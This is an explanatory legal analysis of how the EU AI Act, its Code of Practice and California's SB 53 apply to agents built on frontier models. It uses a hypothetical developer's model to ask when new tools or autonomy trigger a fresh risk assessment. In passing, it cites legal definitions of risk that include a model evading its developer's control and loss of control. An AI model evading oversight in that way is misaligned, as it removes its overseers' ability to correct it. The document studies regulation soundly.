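# How the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to AI agents built on frontier models

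## What do the two laws regulate, and what turns a model into an agent?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both place duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For the largest developers, these duties mainly cover severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Developers must assess these risks and report what they find.

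An agent is a model plus software that lets it take actions, such as editing files, running programs or filling in forms on a website, often over many steps and with little human approval. Developers often build agents from models they have already assessed and released as chatbots. Neither law defines "agent", and it is not obvious whether turning a chatbot into an agent obliges anyone to assess the model or report on it again.

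### From weights to actions

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. California's SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Training starts from roughly random weights. The developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly to make the prediction better. They repeat this over trillions of words. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and both laws use the total to identify the largest models. The weights stay fixed after training, so everyone who uses the model uses the same weights.

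Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of material. A developer might use sample conversations to make the model better at chat, or reinforcement learning, which means letting the model attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the weights to favour whatever scored well.

A chatbot adds very little to the model. A program sends the model the user's message, the conversation so far and some standing instructions, then displays the text that comes back. A person reads that text and decides what, if anything, to do about it.

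An agent needs a scaffold (some developers prefer "harness"), which is software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The loop runs roughly like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model outputs text. Part of it follows a fixed format that names a tool and how to use it: open this web page, run this command.
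3. The scaffold carries out the instruction and adds the result (the contents of the page, an error message) to the record.
4. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the process hits a limit on time or money.

In both a chatbot and an agent, the model turns an input into text. The products differ in what happens to that text. If the model outputs an instruction to delete some old log files, a chatbot's user reads the instruction, while an agent's scaffold deletes the files. A developer can therefore run both products on the same weights at the same time, and can turn a chatbot into an agent without further training.

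The border between weights and scaffolding moves, though. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet (2025) defined agents technically as general-purpose models with scaffolding on top. The talk's two examples of scaffolding were access to external tools and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Tool access fits the definition well, but reasoning now fits less well because developers increasingly train models to reason this way without prompting, which puts the skill in the weights.

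Staes-Polet also described agents operationally, by their autonomy and ability to interact with the world. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission similarly says that an agent must be able to take in and process input from its environment and to execute actions that may affect that environment. It says such an agent "typically" contains a general-purpose model, and is no more precise because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of artefact. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

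An agent's autonomy can be measured practically by counting the actions it takes between human approvals. Its scaffold may ask for approval before every command or let it run for hours without asking. Risk assessors use the term "affordances" for what a model's setting allows it to do, including its tools, computing power and freedom from oversight. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the degree of human oversight as an example of an affordance that developers must examine under the EU's rules, alongside the model's capabilities.

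Affordances matter because they change what a given capability can lead to. Suppose a model's training has left it able to describe how to exploit a flaw in a certain kind of web server. Through a chatbot, someone can obtain the description, and must then find a server and carry out the attack. Give the same weights a command line and several unsupervised hours, and the scaffold can run the attack, feed back the error message when it fails, and run a corrected version. Ordinary mistakes matter more too. If a model picks the right command 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, a task of 200 commands gets through without a mistake only about 13% of the time. A wrong sentence in a chat window can be ignored, whereas a wrong command has already run. (A scaffold can also reduce risk, for instance by blocking certain commands or confining the agent to a sealed-off computer, so an agent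 is not automatically more dangerous than a chatbot on the same weights. It depends on the scaffold.)

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as the world's first comprehensive AI law, which aims to promote the uptake of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 2 covers providers who place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are established (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

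That article names systems and models separately, and the whole Act keeps them separate. One set of rules applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and another applies to AI systems, which are roughly the finished products that people use. Some of the system rules ban particular practices, some require a chatbot to tell users that it is AI, and the most demanding cover "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent usually has a model inside a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

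The model rules have two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, have four further duties, which CSET lists:

- evaluate the model in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks
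- assess and mitigate those risks
- track and report serious incidents
- keep the model secure, both physically and against cyberattack

CSET points out that the Act does not make clear what its duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk require in practice.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of that detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory to that chapter writes a Framework describing its general approach to assessing and limiting severe risks. It also writes a Model Report for each model, explaining to the AI Office (the Commission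 body that supervises general-purpose models) why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code an adequate tool for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A provider that has not signed has the same statutory duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

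The AI Act's duties for model providers started on 2 August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer ones must comply from release. For the first year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had formal powers to demand information, obtain access to a model, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

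The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The duties of model providers were already in force and stayed in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore notes that the package is only partly a postponement of the Act, though people often describe it as one.

### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as a disclosure, reporting and transparency law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces the law back to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and undergo annual independent audits, neither of which SB 53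 requires.

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose ones) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Any company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included, are large frontier developers and have heavier duties. They must publish a Framework and comply with it. The state does not set a tolerable level of risk, but a developer that ignores its own published procedures breaks the law. When large frontier developers deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report with summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers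 publish a shorter report. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns.

SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports on their websites, while the EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office. CSET criticises the Code for requiring developers to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

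SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or engaging "with no meaningful human oversight" in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. (Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualty threshold and the types of conduct as alternatives, which makes the definition look much wider than it is.) The oversight clause matters for agents because software that runs commands can carry out a cyberattack without a human in between, while a chat window that only displays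 text can hardly do so.

SB 53 could still be amended or overridden. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that the past year's attempts to override state AI laws had come from the executive branch and that none was a statute. Congress may also intervene. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

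### Developer D and model M

The following hypothetical example applies both laws to the same facts. Developer D trains a model, M, with 2×10^26 FLOP, which is twenty times the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk and twice California's threshold for a frontier model. D has more than $500 million in revenue, has signed the Code of Practice, and offers M in both the EU and California. In January 2026, D releases M as a chat product and publishes an assessment of M's severe risks, made with that product in mind. Four things happen after the release.

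- Case 1: in June, D launches an agent that runs on the same weights. The scaffold gives it a browser, a command line, saved credentials for the user's accounts, and permission to work for hours without supervision.
- Case 2: in September, D releases a version of M that it has trained further on agent tasks.
- Case 3: a startup, S, builds its own agent on M through D's programming interface.
- Case 4: D runs an agent built on M inside the company only, and no customer ever uses it.

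Case 1 is the hard one for any rule based on training, because D has changed no weights and used no additional FLOP on training, yet M's outputs can now move money or alter a server. In Case 2 the weights change, and the extra training adds to a FLOP total that was already over both thresholds. In Case 3, S never holds the weights. It sends text to D's servers and gets text back, but it writes the scaffold and chooses the tools, so the company that decides what the model can do is not the one that knows it best. In Case 4 nobody outside D has access to the model or the agent, although the agent may be working on D's own code and security systems.

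The dates also matter, because the duties and the powers to enforce them did not begin together in the EU.

| Date | The laws | The example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| January 2026 | | D releases M for chat and publishes its assessment |
| June 2026 | | Case 1: agent on the same weights |
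| 2 August 2026 | AI Office gains enforcement powers over model providers; transparency rules for AI systems begin | |
| September 2026 | | Case 2: M with further training |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit | |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | |

The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Omnibus into account. D released M after 2 August 2025, so M gets no transition period. The AI Act's model duties already applied to D when it launched its agent in June 2026. The AI Office could not yet fine D for breaching them, but it could by September. SB 53 was in force throughout this period.

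Which of these steps obliges D, S or anyone else to assess M again, or to report on it again?

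## Does the EU AI Act treat an agent as a model, a system or both?

The EU AI Act usually treats an agent as both a model and a system. Its rules for models still apply to the model inside the agent, and its separate rules for AI systems apply to the agent as a whole. D's obligations after launching its agent in June therefore depend on whether the model or the system changed, and on whether M's legal status can change while its weights stay the same.

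### The definitions in Article 3

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, checks each of these properties and concludes that an agent has all of them. It matches "varying levels of autonomy" to the range from an agent that asks before every action to one that never asks, and adaptiveness to an agent's memory and its adjustments after feedback.

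They also argue that the clause about influencing an environment captures exactly what separates agents from models that only produce text. That seems too strong. The definition's examples of outputs include content and recommendations, and a recommendation in a chat window can influence what a person does next, so D's chatbot meets the definition as clearly as D's agent does. In June, D went from offering one AI system to offering another, and the definition doesn't set a point at which a system becomes an agent.

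Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act does not define "AI model" itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the category because it does one narrow job. M's training compute was 2,000 times the threshold and it can write both prose and code, so it is clearly a general-purpose model. An agent built on a narrow model, such as one trained only to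 play video games, would be an AI system without a general-purpose model, so the model rules would not apply.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The European Commission's examples include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and problems in controlling autonomous models. Only models can be labelled as having systemic risk, so D's agent cannot carry the label, although M brings the risk into every agent built on it.

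The Act also has a category for general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve multiple purposes, either directly or as part of other systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). D's agent, with its browser and command line, fits that description. An agent that S restricted to sorting invoices probably would not, even if it were built on M. The category matters mainly for the high-risk rules, which depend on what a product is for.

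### Recital 97 and the line between model and system

The Act opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles and guide their interpretation but are not binding on their own. Under Recital 97, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Agentic AI a legal perspective* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, extends the example to "UI/scaffolding" and concludes that agents are "systems by design". The extension is reasonable, because a scaffold, like a user interface, is a component added to the model.

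The line between model and system is harder to place when a developer sells access to a model through a programming interface. Recital 97 lists such interfaces among the ways to place a model on the market, so an interface alone apparently does not turn a model into a system. But if D's interface also runs web searches and executes code on D's servers whenever M outputs a request for them, S would be buying M together with part of a scaffold. The recital offers no test for whether D is then supplying a model or a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of existing definitions, responds to this kind of difficulty, which arises because laws such as the AI Act assign different duties to the providers of models and systems, while the terms fit current technology poorly. It proposes defining a model by its trained parameters and architecture. That would put D's search and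 code tools outside the model, but EU law has not adopted this definition.

Recital 97 is much clearer about a company that puts its own model into its own product. Once the product is on the market or in service, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models "continue to apply in addition to those for AI systems". D is therefore the provider of both M and the agent, and has both sets of duties.

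Under Article 3(9), placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the *first* time, and one of the European Commission's examples is a model inside a chatbot that people can use on the web. D therefore placed M on the market with the chatbot in January, and the duties attached to M continued without restarting when D released the agent in June. If D had launched the same agent first, that launch would have placed M on the market, and D would have had to meet every pre-release duty taking the agent into account.

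### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission says on the AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, that agents are not a separate category because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover them. An agent "typically" contains a model, and it will usually also have some form of interface, which makes it a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission's example of an action that may affect the environment is issuing a function call, a formatted instruction that a scaffold reads and carries out. That is a low threshold, which a chatbot that can look up the weather would arguably meet.

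The Commission adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. It also says providers of such models must consider a model's autonomous capabilities and agentic use when managing its risks.

The Commission's position is still preliminary, and a help-desk answer has less formal standing than the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers either. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on models and has announced that it will base enforcement on its guidelines, so D would take a considerable risk by ignoring them. The guidelines contain no section on agents, and Nannini and colleagues write that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, autonomous tool use or changes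 in behaviour while a system runs. The Commission's answer does mention a recent call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

Whether M's legal position changed in June depends on how the Act classifies models and what it counts as the same model, so the answer does not settle it.

### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as measured by suitable tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific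 panel of independent experts who advise it.

The first route applies to M. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins, because companies allocate their computing power in advance. D would have had to notify before training M, or by mid-August 2025 if training was already under way when the duties began. In either case, M was classified before D had to decide whether to make it a chatbot or an agent, so adding tools later does not change its classification.

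D could have tried to keep M out of the systemic-risk category. Article 52 allows a provider to argue, with its notification, that a model over the threshold exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but the provider must prove it. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, so promising to run M only inside a sealed-off computer would not help. It does consider evidence that the model is less capable than its training would suggest, and its list of information that providers should supply includes "expected tool use".

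If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again after a substantial change in any of the facts behind the decision, so launching an agent could require a new notification. Suppose D had won its case partly because it planned to give M no tools. The June launch would then look very much like such a change, and D would have to notify again. Most developers of agents will never use this route, though, and D could use it only if M performed poorly for its cost.

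### Could tools move a smaller model into the category?

Another company trains a second hypothetical model, N, with 8×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The company gives N the same scaffold that D gave M, which makes N much more useful and perhaps more dangerous.

Turning N into an agent does not change its FLOP count. The European Commission counts the computation used to train the model and, as a general rule, "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Adding a scaffold involves no training, and neither does running N as an agent. The Commission's guidelines also exclude evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so testing N as an agent does not bring it closer to 10^25 FLOP.

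Training N on agent tasks, by contrast, adds to its training compute. If the company uses another 3×10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1×10^25, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. The total probably includes the compute used for the model's practice attempts as well as for updating its weights. The guidelines don't explicitly mention practice attempts, but they count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples. Because further training can push a model over the threshold, providers below it must monitor their total throughout the model's lifecycle.

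Without further training, N can enter the category only if the Commission designates it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, training computation, and numbers of business users and registered end users. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities and mentions "its level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". A model's access to tools depends on how a company has set it up, and N had none before it got its scaffold. On a plain reading of point (e), N's new tools count in favour of designation, and the Commission's answer on agents supports this.

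A narrower reading is possible because the tools appear in a list that begins with "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". Tools might then matter only as conditions for testing N, and N's rating would depend on its best performance with any reasonable set of tools, whether or not customers can buy it with them. Launching an agent would not change N's rating, because testing could already have found those capabilities.

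Even on the plain reading, launching an agent does not reliably lead to designation. N must match the capabilities or impact of the most advanced models, a level the European Commission expects to change as capabilities increase. A scaffold makes N more capable, but it does the same for N's larger competitors. The impact criterion may be easier to meet, since a modest model inside a very popular agent could qualify through its reach. Under the current rules, only training computation requires a provider to notify the Commission, so N's provider has no duty to report the effect of added tools. The extra duties apply only once the Commission tells the provider of its decision. A company that adds a browser and a command line to N can therefore wait for the Commission to notice, and the tools bring N into the category only if the Commission designates it.

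### Does the scaffold belong to the model?

The main published readings agree that both sets of rules can apply to an agent, but they start from different places.

In the talk for The Future Society, Staes-Polet started from the model and treated the scaffolding as an addition. Staes-Polet described the Act's coverage as two overlapping areas, the rules for models in Chapter V and the rules for high-risk systems in Chapter III. Because model providers have the expertise and resources, Staes-Polet gave them particular responsibility for both their own agents and those that other companies build on their models.

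Nannini and colleagues classify an agent as an AI system, not a model. If it is built on another company's model, they write, the law regulates the agent and the model separately, and a different company may be responsible for each. They think the Act deliberately does not mention agents because it regulates systems whatever their architecture. The rules that apply to an agent depend on the field in which it works, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights it affects. They therefore advise providers to begin by listing the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

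Gardhouse and colleagues take a position in between. Most agents are AI systems, and the model rules come on top when there is a general-purpose model inside. But they doubt that the division works well, because a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is in a particular agent with particular tools. The Act assumes that a model or system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and they argue that neither assumption suits agents. (Their agreement with The Future Society is not independent confirmation. Oueslati co-wrote The Future Society's report with Staes-Polet, and *Regulating AI Agents* builds on that report's analysis.)

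The choice of reading makes little difference for D, which provides both M and the agent and so has duties for each under all three readings. It matters more for N. If an agent is a model with scaffolding on top, it is natural to count the tools when judging the model, as Annex XIII seems to do. If the agent is a system and the model is one part of it, the tools belong to the system, as recital 97 implies, and it is odd for them to affect the model's status. The two provisions are compatible if the scaffold belongs to the system but the model's performance with it counts as evidence of the model's capabilities. That is probably the best reading, though no court has tested it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions "admit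 of more than one reasonable interpretation".

Some risks fit neither category. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* who should deal with harm that comes from several agents interacting when no single model output is harmful by itself. They say the Code of Practice acknowledges such risks but does not make clear whether model providers are responsible for them.

### One model from the first training run onwards

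Under the European Commission's guidelines, D's later work does not create a new model. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities, and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers constantly fine-tune, compress and merge their models, which makes it difficult to say where one ends and another begins. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, sums up the rule for the original provider's further work as "never a new model".

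In Case 1, the M inside the agent is the same model that D released in January, because D did not change the weights and the lifecycle explicitly includes a model's use. The same is true in Case 2, even though the weights changed, regardless of how much training D added or whether the September version has a new name and version number. If another company trained M further using more than a third of M's original computation (about 6.7×10^25 FLOP), the Commission would normally treat that company as the provider of a new model, but if D did the same, the model would still be M.

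Under this approach, D doesn't have to notify the Commission of a new model or start its paperwork from scratch in either case. D must still keep its technical documentation up to date, which in September presumably means describing the additional training.

The rule also works against D. If M is one model from its first training run to its last use, the duty to assess its systemic risks lasts just as long, so the January assessment, which D made with a chat product in mind, cannot have fulfilled it permanently. The European Commission says providers must assess and mitigate risks continuously, and may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Its guidelines give no examples of key decisions. Letting M act for hours with a user's saved credentials looks like one, but D could reply that this was a decision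 about a product and that M itself had not changed since January. The Code of Practice, which D has signed, is more specific about when an assessment goes out of date.

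## When do new tools or more autonomy trigger a fresh assessment under the EU Code of Practice?

Under the Code of Practice, D must assess M again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its January case for accepting M's risks has materially weakened. Access to additional tools is one of the Code's examples of such grounds, so launching an agent can trigger a new assessment even though the weights stay the same. The Code is less clear about whether D must finish the new assessment before the launch or may finish it afterwards.

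### From Article 55 to the Code

The binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which doesn't list events that make an earlier assessment out of date. The European Commission says in its guidelines that a provider's measures should be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks, but this standard doesn't set dates for new assessments.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out a procedure for meeting the duty. According to the chapter's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so D could in principle do everything in the Code and still breach Article 55.

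The chapter applies to models and not to AI systems. D might conclude that its scaffold, which belongs to a system, has no place in an assessment of M, but one of the chapter's recitals rules this out. Signatories recognise there that an assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing power available while the model runs. These things matter because they alter the model's effects, for example by making a safeguard less effective. (A filter that checks the text shown to a chat user may never see the commands that a scaffold runs.)

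D has to consider only what is "reasonably foreseeable." It knows what is in the scaffold it plans to launch in June, because its own engineers wrote it. It cannot know every tool that customers might connect to M next year, but it can guess the common ones.

### Versions of one model

The chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and adds that one model may have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes, those "with access to different tools", and those with different safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the model's systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. When the Code compares models with each other, "model" means a single version.

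D's January chatbot and June agent therefore run on two versions of M, and the September release adds a third. The Commission's rule that a provider's further work never creates a new model is about a model that changes as its provider develops it. Under the glossary, however, two versions can have identical weights and differ only in their tools.

D's Model Report has to describe the versions of M that are on the market or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ, so it must eventually cover the agent. The Code's basic rule requires a full assessment before a model is placed on the market. Because M was already on the market, that rule does not apply again in June or September. Any later duty to repeat the assessment has to come from the Code's rules on continuous assessment and on updating the Report.

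### Light evaluations and the full process

Measure 1.2 of the Code of Practice sets up two levels of assessment. At the lower level, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points they choose. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. The Code suggests defining trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances.

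Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. A model often does better when it can work on a problem for longer or make many attempts in parallel, so more inference compute can make it more capable without changing its weights. Affordances, such as tools and freedom from oversight, can have the same effect. Of the suggested trigger points, these two are the best suited to detecting a change from chatbot to agent.

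The list only gives examples, and D does not have to use all of them. Suppose D's trigger points depend only on training compute and calendar dates. Building the June agent takes no training compute, so unless a date falls due, D could launch it without running any light evaluations. The Code requires trigger points to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and D must describe and justify them in its Framework. A company that sells agents would struggle to justify trigger points that new agents do not set off. But the Code sets no minimum, and D could also set a trigger so high, such as a tenfold increase in inference compute, that it rarely applies.

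Signatories must also monitor their models after release. If they offer AI systems built on their own model, they have to monitor the model as part of those systems, so from June D must watch how M behaves inside the agent as well as in the chatbot. Depending on what D learns from light evaluations, monitoring and serious incidents, it may need to widen its assessment or move up to the full process, which has four steps:

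1. Identify the systemic risks, always including the four that the Code specifies.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering information, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

The full process is much slower than an automated test. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most model evaluations, so testing alone may take D about a month. D must carry out the process before placing a model on the market, whenever its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, and for each of the six-monthly updates described below.

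D does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. More generally, a recital says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk at that stage of the model's life. If a browser and a command line hardly affect M's ability to help someone design a pathogen, D can keep its January analysis of that risk and concentrate on cyber offence and loss of control. D would still need a reason for thinking the tools make so little difference, since a browser might help someone find and order laboratory materials.

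### The test in Measure 7.6

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report that D sent to the AI Office in January had to include, besides test results, a detailed justification of why M's systemic risks were acceptable, including the safety margins. It also had to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold and explain how D decided to go ahead.

Measure 7.6 uses this justification as the baseline. Signatories must update the Report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification has been "materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

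- One of the conditions that the signatory listed in the Report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training after the main run, access to additional tools, or more inference compute.
- The model's use, or the way companies build it into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
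- Serious incidents or near misses have happened with this model or a similar one.
- Other developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The June agent fits the second and third examples closely, because M gets new tools and D builds it into a new kind of product. More autonomy can count even if the tools stay the same. Measure 7.6 does not mention autonomy by name, but an appendix to the Code lists the level of human oversight (e.g. "degree of model autonomy") among affordances and other sources of systemic risk. If D later removed the agent's approval prompts, so that it could run 500 commands in a row instead of five, its affordances would change without any new tool.

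The test is whether the justification for accepting the risk still holds, and it can fail before the risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose D's Framework treats M's cyber risk as acceptable if M completes fewer than 50% of a set of simulated attacks, and D has promised to stay below 40% as a safety margin. In January, M completed 15%. If M completes 45% with the new scaffold, it is still under the 50% limit but no longer within the safety margin D relied on, so D must update the Report. If it completes 17%, the justification is about as strong as it was in January.

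A score of 30% is a harder case. M's performance has doubled, which looks like a material change in capabilities, and the Code lists such changes as grounds for an update. On a strict reading, that is enough to require one. I find it more logical to read the list as examples of changes that can undermine D's justification, so a change that the justification already allowed for would not require an update. The Code says that safety margins should take account of capability improvements after the assessment, and a margin would be of little use if D had to start again whenever M used up part of it.

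 The strict reading has a practical advantage, though, since D decides for itself how wide its margin is.

Much therefore depends on what D wrote in January. If D argued that M's cyber risk was acceptable because a person would have to carry out any attack by hand, the June scaffold removes the main support for that argument. If D argued that M failed most simulated attacks even with a command line and hours to work, the agent adds little that D had not already considered. The list of conditions also matters, and "M gains the ability to run commands" is an obvious one to include when assessing a chat product. If D listed it, the June launch meets the first example in Measure 7.6, and if D left it out, the January Report was arguably incomplete.

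### Deadlines

| What happens | What D must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| M reaches one of D's own trigger points | Light evaluation | At that point |
| A deliberate change to M, which D is putting on the market, materially undermines the justification | Full process and updated Report | Before D makes the change available |
| Something else materially undermines the justification | Full process and updated Report | Within a reasonable time after D becomes aware of it |
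| Six months pass and M is among D's most capable models on the market | Full process and updated Report | At least every six months, with three exceptions |

The Code of Practice does not define a "reasonable" time. Once D's management has approved an update, D has five business days to give the AI Office access to it through EU SEND, the platform the European Commission requires providers to use for such documents. D can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers D to be acting in good faith and D promptly sends an interim report containing the justification. This extension covers only the delivery of the Report, so D cannot use it to launch before completing the assessment.

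The six-monthly update covers changes that D considers too small to matter. D can skip it if M's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last Report, if D will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if M counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model that D has already assessed. The no-change exception is stricter than the main test because it omits the word "materially". So even if D decided in June that its agent did not undermine the January justification, M's affordances would have changed, and D would have to give the AI Office an updated Report by July unless another exception applied.

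The backstop covers only a signatory's most capable models. If D released a much stronger model in May and then built a low-cost agent on M in June, the backstop might no longer cover M. D would then have to reassess M only if it judged that the agent materially undermined the January justification.

### Is a new scaffold a "deliberate change to a model"?

The most important ambiguity in Measure 7.6 is whether D's agent counts as a "deliberate change to a model". If it does, D must finish the full process before launch. If it is only a change in how D uses M, D may have a reasonable time to finish, and customers could be using the agent in the meantime.

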